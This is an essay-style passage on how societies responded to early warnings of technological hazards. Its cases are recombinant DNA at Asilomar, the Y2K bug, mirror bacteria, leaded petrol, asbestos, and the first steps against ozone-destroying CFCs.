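In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They then planned to put this recombinant DNA back into the bacterium. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan from Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, and objected that the bacteria might spread cancer. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment.

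The following year Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on three types of experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone observed the moratorium, including scientists who thought it was a mistake.

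The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California to decide whether and how to resume the research. Nobody had seen a recombinant organism harm anyone, and most of the scientists probably lacked the knowledge of infectious disease needed to judge the danger. Some argued from evolution that altered bacteria would compete poorly in the wild, while others tried to imagine what would happen if gut bacteria changed worldwide. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if their work injured somebody. His talk frightened the audience, and the next day a large majority backed a set of recommendations.

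The recommendations sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own precautions, and put off a fifth group as too dangerous. Precautions included physical barriers and strains of *E. coli* meant to be unable to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines that scientists had to follow to receive its money. Companies were free to ignore them but apparently followed them more strictly than most universities did. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few limits on recombinant DNA research.

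Grace concludes that the accidents people feared were close to impossible. The case is therefore nearly a false positive, but that doesn't prove that the scientists were wrong to act. A 1% chance of starting an epidemic would easily justify delaying a few kinds of experiment for seven months, so most of those who urged caution could have done so without thinking disaster likely. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind, and at Asilomar he voted against the organisers' statement.

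The precautions had one lasting benefit. Many scientists from other fields had been entering molecular biology without training in how to handle microbes, and Asilomar forced them to learn. Berg and the geneticist George Church both told Grace that this was among Asilomar's most important results.

It is less clear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. Grace also points out that partial protection helps much less against an extreme hazard. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If each escape gives people a stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month.

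We also don't know whether the scientists would have stopped for good if the evidence had looked worse. They wanted to get on with promising work, and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science. They also tended to think that only other people's experiments were dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his doubts if the experiment had been his own.

The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised the conference for considering only experiments that the participants wanted to do. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, although one working group called for a treaty against military uses. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace there was little time for dangers more than five years away. He and Berg defended the narrow agenda, saying such a meeting can settle scientific questions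 but not moral or political ones. The narrow agenda may be why the participants reached agreement, but it left the question of misuse to other people.

Critics also objected that scientists had kept the decision for themselves. The organisers invited lawyers and many journalists, but few specialists in public health or the environment. They planned to issue their own report without a vote, gave in when participants insisted on one, and then edited the text again. They also declined to publish a dissenting working group's objections at length. Krimsky suspected that they feared a public disagreement would lead outsiders to take control.

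Many participants wanted to avoid outside regulation, and MIRI considers it plausible that the conference achieved this. Self-interest therefore favoured safety here, but mainly because scientists feared lawsuits and legislation. They could coordinate because the field was small, depended on one main funder and had few commercial interests. The astronomer Martin Rees doubts that such a consensus would be as easy to reach now, because competition and commercial pressure are stronger.

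### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. Many programs would read the year 2000 as 1900. A person born in 1965 would appear to be minus 65 years old, and a security pass valid until 2001 would seem to have expired almost a century earlier. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s, and he told Congress that nobody had expected them to last more than a few years.

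Some Y2K faults caused problems before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old woman who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her year of birth was stored as 88. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler tested one of its plants by setting the clocks forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so nobody could enter or leave, and the time clocks used to calculate wages stopped working. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers at its food factories. About 83 of them used dates, and roughly three of those (4%) had faults. Kraft had good reason to look for these faults, because it would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor, but it had to test hundreds of sound controllers to find them.

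Warnings about the Y2K bug had circulated among programmers since the 1980s. In a British survey in May 1995, 70% of computer managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and 8% of organisations had fully checked their systems. By 1997 most British audit firms had given clients a stronger incentive to act by telling them that auditors might not be able to approve their accounts unless they made sure their essential systems would work. The US government set up a national council in February 1998, and a centre under the United Nations worked with officials in more than 170 countries (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000).

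Y2K was an easier problem than the ones Olson described. A company whose payroll program failed would suffer most of the damage itself, so it gained from its own repairs even if nobody else made any. It also knew the exact deadline. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a 1999 government report, adds that public scrutiny led firms to invest more, which reduced the harm they might have caused to others.

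John Koskinen, who led the American effort to fix the Y2K bug, put worldwide spending at $200 billion, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives about $300 billion, and some estimates reach $500 billion.

The date change on 1 January 2000 caused very little disruption. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists delayed health insurance payments, a partly disabled spy satellite system and trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places. Most of these faults were fixed quickly. The committee judged that the money spent on earlier repairs had been necessary. Koskinen agreed, and in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) he took the lack of disruption as a sign that the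 repairs had worked.

The economist John Quiggin, by contrast, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the spending was wasted, and that for all but a few critical systems it would have been cheaper to fix faults as they appeared. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern European countries did little or nothing, yet they too had little trouble when 2000 began. Many small American businesses also prepared little and had no serious trouble.

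Quiggin adds that signs of waste were visible beforehand. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. No critical system reportedly failed that year, so he thought the best forecast for 2000 was zero critical failures. That was reasonable, but seeing no failures in 1999 is compatible with an expected number for that year as high as three, which would imply about six more from 2000 onwards. Six critical failures could do real damage, but far less than the general collapse that some people were predicting.

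Defenders of the spending offer explanations for why unprepared countries had so little trouble. These countries may have relied less on computers, copied solutions that others had paid to develop, or done more work in the last two months than anyone noticed. Some turned their clocks back. Quiggin finds the first explanation absurd for Italy, and he asks why Australia didn't copy other people's solutions too if the second is right. But Italy had worked on its critical systems, so its experience is better evidence against checking every system than against doing any checks at all. Rankin mentions in *Rankin On Thursday* (2000) that The Gambia, a poor country, did have major problems.

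Some of the people in this dispute also had reputations at stake. Thomas had led the international year 2000 services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, while Quiggin had predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. The truth most likely lies between their positions. The research firm IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion, according to Computerworld, or roughly a quarter to a third of a total between $200 billion and $300 billion. The Senate committee's own evidence supports the claim that spending was excessive. In early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but tests late that year found a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

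### Why successful prevention looks like waste

People would expect a quiet night whether the repairs had worked or had never been necessary, so a quiet night is little evidence of which was true. Suppose that beforehand the bug seemed equally likely to be serious or trivial. A trivial bug always leads to a quiet night. With a serious bug, a country has a 90% chance of a quiet night if it repaired everything, 60% if it repaired only its most important systems, and 20% if it did nothing.

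| Country that had a quiet night | Chance that the bug was serious, judging from that country alone |
|---|---|
| Repaired everything | 47% |
| Repaired its most important systems | 38% |
| Did nothing | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why both sides argued about Italy rather than the United States. A quiet night in a well-prepared country barely changes the original estimate of 50%, and what people can learn from a quiet night elsewhere depends on how much work had really been done there.

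The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) compares the repairs to insurance, because a homeowner whose house doesn't burn down has not wasted the premium. The comparison is fair, but someone still has to check whether the premium was too high for the risk. Quiggin found that neither Australia nor the United States published a serious study of costs and benefits. The people in charge did not want to learn that they had overspent, and nobody demanded an inquiry after a success.

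Incentives were also lopsided before the date. A manager who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while one who waited would get little thanks for saving money and might be sued if a system failed. In Quiggin's view, this made scepticism a kind of public good, because society would have gained from more sceptics but each of them would have been blamed if wrong.

In this case self-interest led people to do too much, rather than too little as in Olson's theory, because everyone could imagine being sued over a computer failure on a known date. Managers face much less pressure from a danger with no date and no obvious culprit. People who remember only that the year 2000 passed quietly may also take the next warning less seriously.

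### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would be an organism with all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades, partly because they break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs.

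In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. A 299-page technical report set out their reasons. Immune systems recognise invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* (Hunt, 2024) quotes the group as unable to rule out deadly infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including people. Jonathan Jones, one of the group, thought the chance of something bad happening was low but the consequences "really awful".

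Several members of the group had hoped to make mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026). Their own analysis changed their minds, and some gave up work they had begun. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own research. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), delivered to a workshop, cites an earlier warning, a 1992 letter in Science that said mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life and urged scientists to consider the matter in detail before they started. Nobody published such a detailed analysis for another 32 years. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union, the United States and China funded mirror-life projects in the meantime, some as recently as 2019.

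No mirror bacterium exists to test, so the evidence consists of reasoning from known biology. Such a bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life", kz24.news, 2026) reports that British government advisers have also noted that reversed molecules might help the bacterium evade the immune system but make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Having fewer nutrients and more difficulty infecting cells could make mirror bacteria less dangerous than the warning suggests. The safest way to find out is to study isolated mirror molecules, which carry little risk because they can't reproduce.

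Scientists can hold off on creating mirror life without giving up much for now, because few careers or companies depend on it. *Biological risk from the mirror world* (2024) describes a small field with little funding, in which most researchers had assumed that mirror life would be harmless because it would barely interact with ordinary life. The scientists who issued the warning don't want to ban mirror-image drugs. They estimated that making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which lasted more than 12 years. More careers and companies could come to depend on mirror life as the technology improves.

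"Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) asked scientists not to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to support it, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), hundreds of scientists, security experts and policymakers supported the need for safeguards at later meetings at Asilomar and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025, and specialists met again in Singapore in September 2026.

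The apparent consensus calls for some caution because several of these discussions have the same organiser. The scientists behind the warning convene meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also helped to pay for a gathering of more than 125 people run by two American universities. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) records that this gathering discussed how safety rules might develop alongside the science, but did not debate whether such work should ever take place. The gathering started from a more permissive position than the original warning.

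*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, summarises a 2026 argument by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that rules on mirror life would come too late if they developed alongside the science. Containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so people could not learn from a small failure in the way Rohin Shah hoped they would with AI. RAND expects that some people may try to create mirror life anyway, because they reject the warning, trust their own precautions or want a weapon. Szilárd tried to keep dangerous knowledge among friendly countries, but RAND considers secrecy unworkable and destabilising when so many laboratories have the skills. It recommends that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China.

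The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that nobody is now trying to make a mirror bacterium, as far as the scientists behind the warning know. Their warning is probably part of the reason, since some of them might otherwise have continued working towards one, but making one was still at least a decade away. The warning's effect will also be hard to judge later. If nobody ever makes a mirror bacterium, nobody will find out how dangerous one would have been, and the warning may come to look like a false alarm.

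Almost all restraint on mirror life research is still voluntary. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reported that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Proposals include international rules, a refusal by public funders to pay for the work, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA and unusual mirror-image ingredients. Until governments turn some of these proposals into law, a laboratory with its own money can ignore them. An international working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is preparing recommendations on where to put such controls. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that research with other aims could also bring mirror life closer, so a promise not to pursue the organism itself may not be enough.

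## Leaded petrol and asbestos after the first warnings

Scientists warned about recombinant DNA and mirror life before companies or consumers depended on either technology. Warnings about leaded petrol also came before it went on sale, but by then its makers had worked out how much money it could earn them. Drivers burned it for almost a century. Warnings about asbestos are even older, and some countries still use it.

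### A warning before the first sale

An engine knocks when fuel in its cylinders ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power and limits how far the engine can compress the fuel. In December 1921, a team under Thomas Midgley at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that enough to treat a gallon cost a penny, and that Midgley expected to make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

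Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe a letter from the chemist William Mansfield Clark to the US Public Health Service in October 1922, less than four months before leaded petrol went on sale. Clark warned that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The service asked the companies instead. Midgley replied that they had given the question serious thought but had no experimental data.

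GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. In 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, obtained the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in internal letters, in case one leaked to the newspapers.

In the last week of October 1924, men making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and some ended up in straitjackets. Of the 49 workers, five died and 35 suffered severe poisoning. Men had already died at GM's plant in Ohio and DuPont's in New Jersey. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the total deaths at the three plants at 13 to 15.

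New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the last Bayway victim died, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests had found no danger to the public. Critics, including Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

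### The Kehoe rule

The Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. He told the participants that even if they decided such a substance was harmful, no federal law would let his service control its interstate sale.

Everyone agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, so the argument was about the risk to the public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who had predicted a month earlier that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard of Ethyl told the conference that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. He asked whether the industry should give it up because some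 animals had died in some experiments.

Robert Kehoe, a young medical researcher who advised Ethyl, said the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard", but that nobody should throw away such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". This offer sounded reasonable and became known as the Kehoe rule. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why it suited the industry. The company was right to keep selling leaded petrol if it was harmless, and could keep selling it even if it was harmful until somebody proved the harm, which would take many years while the public suffered.

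A doctor whose hospital had treated the Bayway workers proposed the opposite rule, that nobody should sell leaded petrol until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. Taken literally, his rule was just as hard to satisfy, because no experiment can prove that a substance never harms anyone. A fair rule would have had to specify how much evidence was enough and who would collect it.

The conference left the question to a committee of medical experts, which reported in January 1926. The committee had examined 134 drivers, garage workers and filling-station attendants who used leaded petrol, 57 similar men who did not, and 61 men from dusty lead factories. It found that some of the men had stored a little lead in their bodies, but saw no obvious poisoning from petrol. It concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban.

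A study of that size could easily have missed a serious danger. Suppose leaded petrol poisoned one user in 1,000 within two years. A study of 134 men would have had an 87% chance of finding no cases (0.999¹³⁴), but the same rate across the American population would have meant more than 100,000 victims. The study would also have missed a disease that took ten years to appear.

The committee relied on an Ethyl test, in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, to estimate how much lead people in the street would breathe. One member tentatively calculated a concentration of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre of air. By the 1960s the concentration in American cities was above 1 microgram, more than 50 times that estimate. Traffic had grown enormously, which explains part of the difference, but Kovarik argues that the test was misleading because lead would build up in an engine only at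 first.

The committee knew that its evidence was limited. It warned that wider use of leaded petrol might create a hazard, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". It also urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. The Public Health Service instead accepted Kehoe's view that the industry should pay for further research.

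The confidence claim failed for leaded petrol at the second of the five steps. People noticed the danger before leaded petrol was first sold, and in 1926 a committee said what still needed measuring, but nobody independent of the industry measured it for about 40 years.

### Kehoe's laboratory and Patterson's measurements

The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his research. He was also Ethyl's medical director. He taught that lead occurred naturally in the body, that people got rid of it about as fast as they absorbed it, and that it did no harm below a certain level in the blood. By his own account, his laboratory was the only source of new information about safe levels of lead.

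Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was natural because he found it in everyone he tested, but his comparison groups had also been exposed to lead. At GM's Ohio plant, the workers who did not handle the additive shared contaminated buildings with the men who did. When critics objected, he tested villagers in Mexico, who ate from pottery that contained lead. His chemicals, instruments and laboratory air also contained lead.

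Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), ran into the same contamination while measuring lead to date the Earth. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, and realised that other scientists had been mistaking recent pollution for natural background levels. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times more lead than their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech. Later samples of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed that far more lead had settled since the industrial revolution than before it.

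Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publication so that others could see the mistakes. Soon afterwards Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of his university's trustees tried to get him fired. Needleman's account draws on a letter Patterson wrote to him in 1992, so it may reflect Patterson's view of why he lost the contracts.

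Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a US Senate committee in 1966. Kehoe said there was no evidence that lead from petrol endangered the public. Patterson replied that health agencies should never have worked with the industry to decide whether its product was safe. He had shown that people had put the lead in the environment, but not that typical amounts made anyone ill. Showing that required blood tests sensitive enough to detect small quantities, and *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that these became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

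### Taking the lead out

In 1970 the new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Research Council to assess lead in the air. The council left Patterson off the panel. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, several of the people involved had ties to the oil and lead industries. The EPA therefore did not base its health assessment on the panel's 1972 report, although the lead industry cited it in publicity. The agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol, and in 1976 a court upheld the order.

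By then the car industry's interests had changed. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and from 1975 American carmakers fitted most new cars with catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins converters, so GM, which had once profited from leaded petrol, now needed unleaded petrol. This change removed a powerful opponent of restrictions on lead, though health research and the EPA's persistence also mattered.

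Leaded petrol had almost disappeared from the American market by 1986, and European bans were in place by 2000. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners then spent 19 years persuading the remaining countries to stop selling it. Only a handful still sold it by 2016, according to Arab News' *Eradication of leaded petrol to save $2.4tr for global economy* (2021). Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021.

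Between 1926 and 1985, Americans alone burned more than six million tons of lead in petrol. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, links lead to attention problems and lower intelligence in children, and to high blood pressure, kidney disease, stroke and early death in adults. Researchers have found no safe level of exposure.

UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion every year. These figures depend on models, because nobody can count the people who would have died if drivers had kept using it. The estimate of deaths varies with how much small amounts of lead are thought to raise the risk of heart disease and stroke, which have many other causes. The financial estimate also depends on the value economists put on a life and on lost intelligence.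 UNEP led the campaign against leaded petrol and had some reason to prefer a high estimate. But even if both figures were ten times too high, the world would be preventing 120,000 premature deaths and saving $245 billion a year.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn, which made it useful in insulation, brakes and building materials. People who breathe in the fibres can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is nearly always fatal.

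In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. The government waited three decades before it ordered a proper study. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined had scarred lungs. Regulations in 1931 required factories to control the dust, but did not protect most people who handled finished asbestos products in shipyards and on building sites.

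The cancers took longer to identify. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in dusty parts of a British asbestos factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. He found a lower risk among men who had worked there for less time before the 1931 rules, which suggested that dust control helped. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and his colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma, nearly all in people with links to a South African asbestos mining district. Some of them had lived near the mines but never worked with asbestos.

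People noticed the hazard of asbestos, measured part of it and agreed on rules within 33 years. The fourth and fifth steps failed because the rules left out many people at risk and governments were slow to extend them when research revealed new dangers. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, and a ban across the European Union took full effect in 2005, 107 years after Deane's report.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban almost all asbestos products in 1989. Two years later the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026) describes how the ruling discouraged the agency from regulating existing chemicals for decades, until Congress changed the law in 2016. In 2024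 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used commercially in the country. Some companies have up to 12 years to comply, according to Rodgers (2026), in *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*.

Industry groups sued over the EPA's 2024 asbestos rule because they thought it was too strict, while health groups and a trade union sued because they thought it was too weak. In May 2026 the industry groups dropped their claim that the EPA had exaggerated the risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026), the companies were already complying with a requirement, so winning on that point would no longer have helped them. Campaigners, however, took the decision as an admission that the science was sound.

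On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban, leaving it in force. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, explains that the judges held that none of the challengers had shown that the rule injured them, so they never considered whether the rule was right. The union had described thousands of exposed workers but had not named one. The firefighters had cited evidence that their mesothelioma rate was twice the general population's, but the court considered their claim of increased risk too vague.

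The ban also leaves old asbestos in buildings, where repairs and demolition can release it. The EPA plans to propose rules for this older asbestos by June 2027, after missing an earlier deadline. Many other countries, including Russia, China and India, still allowed asbestos in the early 2020s, when mines were producing more than a million tonnes a year.

### Why the harm lasted so long

Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after a person first breathes in asbestos fibres. This delay weakens the incentive to prevent harm, even for a company that expects to pay for all of it. A company that can earn 5% a year on its money needs to set aside only £142,000 today to pay a £1 million claim in 40 years.

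| Delay before a £1 million claim | Money needed today at 5% a year | Money needed today at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £907,000 | £826,000 |
| 20 years | £377,000 | £149,000 |
| 40 years | £142,000 | £22,000 |

The managers who made the decision will usually have retired by then, and the company may no longer exist. Workers may also be unable to prove which employer exposed them.

A dangerous product can also look safe because its harm takes time to appear. At the 1925 conference Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of selling leaded petrol should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. That was long enough to reveal a poison that acts within weeks, but not one that acts slowly.

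Producers also had far more at stake than any single member of the public. Midgley expected a profit of $36 million a year, which would go to a few companies. Harm of the same value, spread across the public, would have cost the average American about 32 cents a year. Mancur Olson's theory predicts that the companies would organise and the public would not, even if the total harm were many times larger than the profit.

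The executives shared the public's interest in safety, since they and their children breathed the same air as everyone else, and lead had already poisoned Midgley himself. But each executive gained much more from selling the additive than he could expect to lose from breathing a little more lead, and stopping sales would have mostly protected other people.

Some of the doubt about these hazards was honest, but companies also had reason to maintain it. Under the Kehoe rule, critics had to prove their case, so the industry only had to show that some uncertainty remained. The industry also paid for most of the research, so it could influence which questions scientists asked. In 1975, when American refiners had already been ordered to reduce lead, a defender of the additive still argued that ignorance about its effects justified more research but not strict limits.

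Asbestos companies sometimes preferred to avoid publicity about asbestosis. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, discussed with a lawyer at Johns-Manville, a larger asbestos company, whether a trade magazine should publish articles about the disease. Simpson wrote that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better.

### What the decision makers knew

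The people who allowed leaded petrol in 1926 had a serious case. Lead made higher compression possible, so engines got more work out of each gallon, and many experts feared that the oil would run out within decades. Nobody could yet measure small amounts of lead reliably. Most of the public health experts at the conference, not only those paid by the industry, thought it unfair to ban a product without proof that it hurt the public. In *The Polluters*, a review of a book on the history of pollution, Howard (2011) describes many of the scientists and engineers who enabled polluters as intelligent and often well-meaning. Asbestos also had real benefits, because it protected people from fire.

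Critics who know how leaded petrol turned out can pick out Henderson's accurate prediction and forget the many alarms that came to nothing. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) mostly collects false negatives such as leaded petrol, so readers can't tell from it how often similar warnings turn out to be wrong.

Letters and internal reports from the time weaken this defence. In September 1924, a month before the Bayway deaths, visiting DuPont engineers found the refinery's safety precautions "grossly inadequate". After the deaths, the companies blamed careless workers. At a press conference that October, Midgley poured what he presented as tetraethyl lead over his hands to show that it was safe, although he had recently spent a long holiday in Florida recovering from lead poisoning.

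The companies also misled the public about alternatives. Midgley, who later helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available that would prevent knocking. But in a 1922 paper he had written that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce it. A few months after the conference, Frank Howard wrote privately that petrol blended with benzene prevented knocking as well as leaded petrol did, or better.

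The alternatives to lead had drawbacks. Alcohol had to make up 10–20% of the fuel to match a few grams of lead, and benzene is itself poisonous. The companies could have argued that lead was cheaper and more convenient, but they claimed instead that it had no substitute, which made banning it seem to mean giving up the modern car.

Some of the experts who reassured the public had doubts. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote in a confidential letter that he was "convinced that there is some hazard". Hayhurst, a secret consultant to Ethyl, wrote an unsigned editorial for a public health journal supporting claims of "complete safety". In private he agreed with a colleague who thought that lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that human progress could not continue under restrictions based on that view. He had publicly presented a judgment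 about how much risk people should accept as a finding that there was no risk.

Given the evidence it had, the 1926 committee took a defensible risk when it chose not to recommend a ban and let sales resume while the government watched for harm. The failure to keep watching is much harder to excuse, because the committee had asked for continued monitoring, and a study of a few hundred people would have cost very little compared with the profits from leaded petrol.

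Other governments restricted lead without waiting for complete proof. *Round and Round It Goes* records that by 1934 nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted lead paint, based mostly on reports about children in hospital. Doctors could tell that lead had poisoned those children, but nobody could identify a particular child whom exhaust fumes had made slightly less intelligent.

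## Ozone and climate compared

Thomas Midgley, who had found that lead stopped engines knocking, also helped invent a safer fluid for refrigerators. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. The chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that Midgley's team developed around 1930 did not burn and were not toxic. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics.

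CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer, and governments ended nearly all production of them within about 36 years of the first warning. Over the same period, governments failed to stop the rise in emissions of carbon dioxide (CO₂), the main cause of global warming. Both problems come from invisible gases from useful products. These gases build up in the air for decades, spread around the world and harm people who did not release them. Scientists predicted the harm in both cases before anyone could observe it.

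The comparison may therefore help explain why people mitigate some risks and not others. But ozone and climate differ in several ways, and two cases can't show which difference mattered. Changes over time within each case are a better guide.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up. It absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. CFCs are so stable that they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting with anything. Higher up, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

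Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn an ozone molecule (O₃) and a loose oxygen atom (O) into two molecules of ordinary oxygen (O₂). The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. They estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and might reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 concentration. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

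### From a warning to a treaty

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the theory but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Robert Kehoe had made much the same offer for leaded petrol in 1925. This time Congress set a lower burden of proof. In 1977 it told the EPA to regulate any substance that the agency could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and endanger people.

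The following year the government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use, but this use was easy to ban because consumers were already avoiding them, one large manufacturer had given up CFCs in 1975, and other propellants were cheaper.

Progress then stalled. The European Community, whose producers feared losing exports, only capped production capacity and cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30%. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses had made up for the decline in spray cans. Estimates of the danger also kept changing, so a government that wanted to wait could cite the latest figure. The US National Academy of Sciences' estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued went from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984.

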